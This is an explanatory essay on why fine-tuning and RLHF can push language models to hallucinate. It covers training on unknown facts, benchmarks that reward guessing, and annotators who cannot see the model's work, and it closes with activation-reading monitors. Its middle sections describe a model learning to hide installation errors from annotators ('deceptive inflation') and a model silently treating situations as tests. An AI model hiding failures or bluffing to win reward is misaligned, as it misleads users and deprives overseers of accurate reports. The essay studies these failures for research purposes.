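Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea, which they credit to Gao, John Schulman and several others. To find out what their model, Google's PaLM 2-S, already knew, they first wrote ten prompts for each question, each with different examples. For each prompt, they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 answers generated with some randomness, for a total of 170 answers per question.

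- A fact was highly known if the most probable answer was right for all ten prompts.
- It was maybe known if the most probable answer was right for some of them.
- It was weakly known if only some of the random answers were right.
- It was unknown if none of the 170 answers was right.

The question "Who founded Science of Mind?" was classified as highly known to the model. The question about Benedict was classified as unknown, and the model's answers to it included Louisiana, New Mexico and Texas. About 36% of the facts in the collection were unknown to the model.

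The researchers then trained copies of the model on different sets of facts and tested them on other questions. Every training answer was true. They either stopped training when performance on a separate set of questions peaked, after five to ten passes through the data, or continued for 50 passes.

| Facts used in training | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, stopped early | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
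|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 passes through facts it hadn't known, the model got only 55.8% of the highly known questions right, although it had answered them all correctly before training. The damage came late because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Gekhman and colleagues summarise the effect as

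accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k and u are the shares of the training set that consist of known and unknown facts the model has learned. If half of the facts are known and half are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%. Once it has learned the rest too, its score should fall to 36.4%.

The table also shows that the best training facts were those the model partly knew. Another model might know the same facts perfectly or not at all, so the best training set depends on the model as well as the facts.

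The experiment supports the hidden-knowledge argument but doesn't prove it. It tested one model on short factual questions and trained it only by imitation. It also used the drop in accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination, although accuracy could also fall because training on new facts overwrote old ones. Later research looked more closely at the mechanism. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that Kang and colleagues found a model's answers to unfamiliar questions imitate the answers that went with unfamiliar questions in its training data, which is closer to what the argument predicts. Sun and colleagues found a different kind of damage, in which newly learned answers also become more probable in contexts where they don't belong.

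### Why guessing pays

A model can also learn to bluff without copying anyone. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem partly to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text, and partly to how people score models afterwards.

They prove that, for a model fresh from the first stage,

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ.

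The misclassification rate is how often the model, used as a judge, fails to tell true statements from false ones. V and E are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated, which is usually small at this stage. If someone never appears in the training text, the model can only guess whether a given date is their birthday, so its misclassification rate is about 0.5. With one valid date and 364 wrong ones, the formula puts the error rate at 1 − 1/364 or higher, and a random guess is wrong that often. For facts with no pattern, the researchers expect the model's error rate to be at least the fraction of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

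Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. If Model A declines the other 40 and Model B guesses and gets four of them right, Model B scores 64 and Model A scores 60.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
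| False statements | 0 | 36 |
| Score with no penalty for errors | 60 | 64 |
| Score if each error costs a point | 60 | 28 |

With no penalty for errors, B scores higher. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers optimise their models for tests like this, and that adding a few special tests for hallucination won't change the incentive. They want the main benchmarks to stop penalising uncertainty. If benchmarks deducted a point for each error, guessing would be worthwhile only when the guess had a better than even chance of being right.

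This account doesn't require the annotator to know anything that the model doesn't. It also qualifies the point in Gao's essay that reinforcement learning pushes a model to become well calibrated because overconfidence lowers its reward. That is true only if the reward penalises a wrong answer more than an admission of ignorance. Under the usual scoring, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns more reward on average than "I don't know".

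Preference comparisons can bias the reward in the same direction. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models learn this preference. If 70% of annotators pick the confident version of an answer, the Bradley-Terry formula gives that version a reward 0.85 higher, whether or not the confidence is warranted. But Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF reduces some errors, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which annotators may recognise more easily than a wrong birthday.

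Better labels and scoring would probably not remove every error. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a mathematical proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on all possible inputs. A model could still give fewer confident answers to questions it can't answer.

### Testing the model before writing the label

The direct remedy for the hidden-knowledge problem is to test which facts the model already knows before training on them. Gekhman and colleagues removed the unknown facts from their training sets, and the models lost very little accuracy even after 50 passes. Stopping training early worked about as well and didn't require testing every fact. *Gradual Learning* (2024) describes similar evidence that training a model on facts it is likely to get right improves its accuracy on new questions and preserves its existing abilities.

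Removing unknown facts prevents the harm but doesn't teach the model to admit ignorance. One way to teach this is to keep the questions the model fails and change their answers to "I don't know". Kang and colleagues' finding suggests that the model would then give similar answers to other unfamiliar questions. Annotators would have to write answers that reflect what the model knows, rather than the correct answer about Benedict.

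Tests like these can mislabel facts. A model that picks birthdays at random has a 36% chance of getting the right one at least once in 160 tries, and the method above would then count the birthday as weakly known. Requiring several correct answers would reduce this problem but would miss facts that the model recalls only with the right prompt. Labels can also go out of date during training, as the loss of highly known facts shows.

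When nobody has the right answer to compare against, the consistency of a model's answers can suggest whether it knows. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. An annotator who saw only one of them would have had little reason to doubt it, but seeing all three would have made the guessing obvious. Consistency doesn't prove knowledge, though, since a model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it every time.

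### When the annotator can't see the work

An annotator may also misjudge an answer because they can't see what the model did or don't have time to check it. This problem differs from the Benedict example, where the annotator knows the facts but not what the model knows. When a model has run a program in the background, the annotator is missing facts about the world, which a log file could supply.

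Lang and colleagues analyse RLHF when annotators see only part of what happened. In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages. The annotator sees some observations o and forms a belief B(s|o) about the events s behind them. They then compare expected values under that belief, so the reward model learns

G_obs(s) = the value the annotator expects after seeing what s looks like,

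instead of the true value G(s). The policy is trained to produce events that look good.

In a hypothetical case, a successful installation prints a confirmation. An annotator who sees a blank screen thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant did nothing and a 10% chance that it hid a failure.

| What happened | Screen | True value | Value the annotator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation failed, error visible | Error message | −5 | −5 |
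| Installation failed, error hidden | Blank | −6 | −0.6 |
| Nothing attempted | Blank | 0 | −0.6 |

The hidden failure is worse than the visible one because the user won't know that anything needs fixing. With β at 1, an annotator who could see everything would prefer the hidden failure only 27% of the time. This annotator, who can't see the failure, prefers it 99% of the time, so training teaches the assistant to hide errors. The annotator would favour the visible error only if they put the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

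Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The policy makes the annotator overestimate its results more than the best policy would. In the opposite pattern, overjustification, the policy gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is. Suppose a quiet backup is worth 5, but the annotator sees nothing and expects 2. Printing a thousand-line log lowers the true value to 4, because it takes up the user's time and patience, but it also raises the annotator's estimate to 4. RLHF then favours the log, although the user would be better off without it. The researchers prove that if each state always produces the same observation, any policy that looks best to the annotator but isn't must show at least one of these faults.

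The proof assumes that annotators follow the formula exactly, which real people don't. Lang and colleagues expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. They also cite 2024 experiments in which deceptive behaviour emerged when annotators had incomplete information or limited time.

If the software has a model of what annotators believe when they see a blank screen, it can correct for some of this, and doing so improved results in small experiments. But some information may be impossible to recover. If the annotator always thinks that a blank screen is equally likely to mean "nothing attempted" or "hidden failure", their choices depend only on the average value of the two. Values of 0 and −6 produce the same choices as −3 and −3, however many comparisons the annotator makes. The researchers use the term "ambiguity" for whatever the choices leave undetermined. It disappears in some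 settings, but in others it is large enough to allow a policy with arbitrarily bad results.

An annotator who knew the model's exact policy, understood the environment perfectly and reasoned without error would give correct feedback even without seeing the results. For instance, they would know that this assistant always attempts the installation and always hides failures, so a blank screen must mean a failure. Lang and colleagues describe this case as unrealistic, but it shows that knowing enough about the learner can make up for not seeing its work.

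### Reading the model's internals

Annotators could avoid questioning a model repeatedly if software could read what the model knows from its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs. There is evidence that activations contain this information. Kalai and colleagues cite research in which activations helped predict whether an answer was accurate. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a finding that larger models can estimate reasonably well whether their own answers to multiple-choice and true-or-false questions are right.

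Newer tools translate activations into text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, describes a method that trains two copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both receive a higher reward the closer the match is. In pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so in its output. The researchers checked such cases with other methods.

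The training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation, but doesn't directly reward it for being true or readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions nevertheless became more informative during training. An annotator who wants to know whether a model is recalling "Hubbard County" or making it up would still need evidence that the description is right about that answer.

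A second tool, the J-lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents partway through its processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. The original averages measurements from many positions in a text, including some very noisy ones. The new version groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor results. *Circuits Updates* presents its findings as preliminary, like experiments shared at a lab meeting.

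These tools matter more now because it is becoming harder for teachers to learn what a model knows from its written reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Lindsey writes that the decline in readable reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Translating activations into text is proving feasible, but the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

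Monitors of this kind look for misbehaviour. To help annotators choose labels, a tool would need to show, for each fact, whether the model is recalling it or guessing. There would also need to be evidence that the model uses the information the tool finds. Researchers have been able to identify the requested object from the internal activity of robot policies that then reached for something else. Similarly, a tool might find "Hubbard County" in a language model's activations even though the model never gives that answer, and an annotator who trusted the tool would wrongly label the fact as known.
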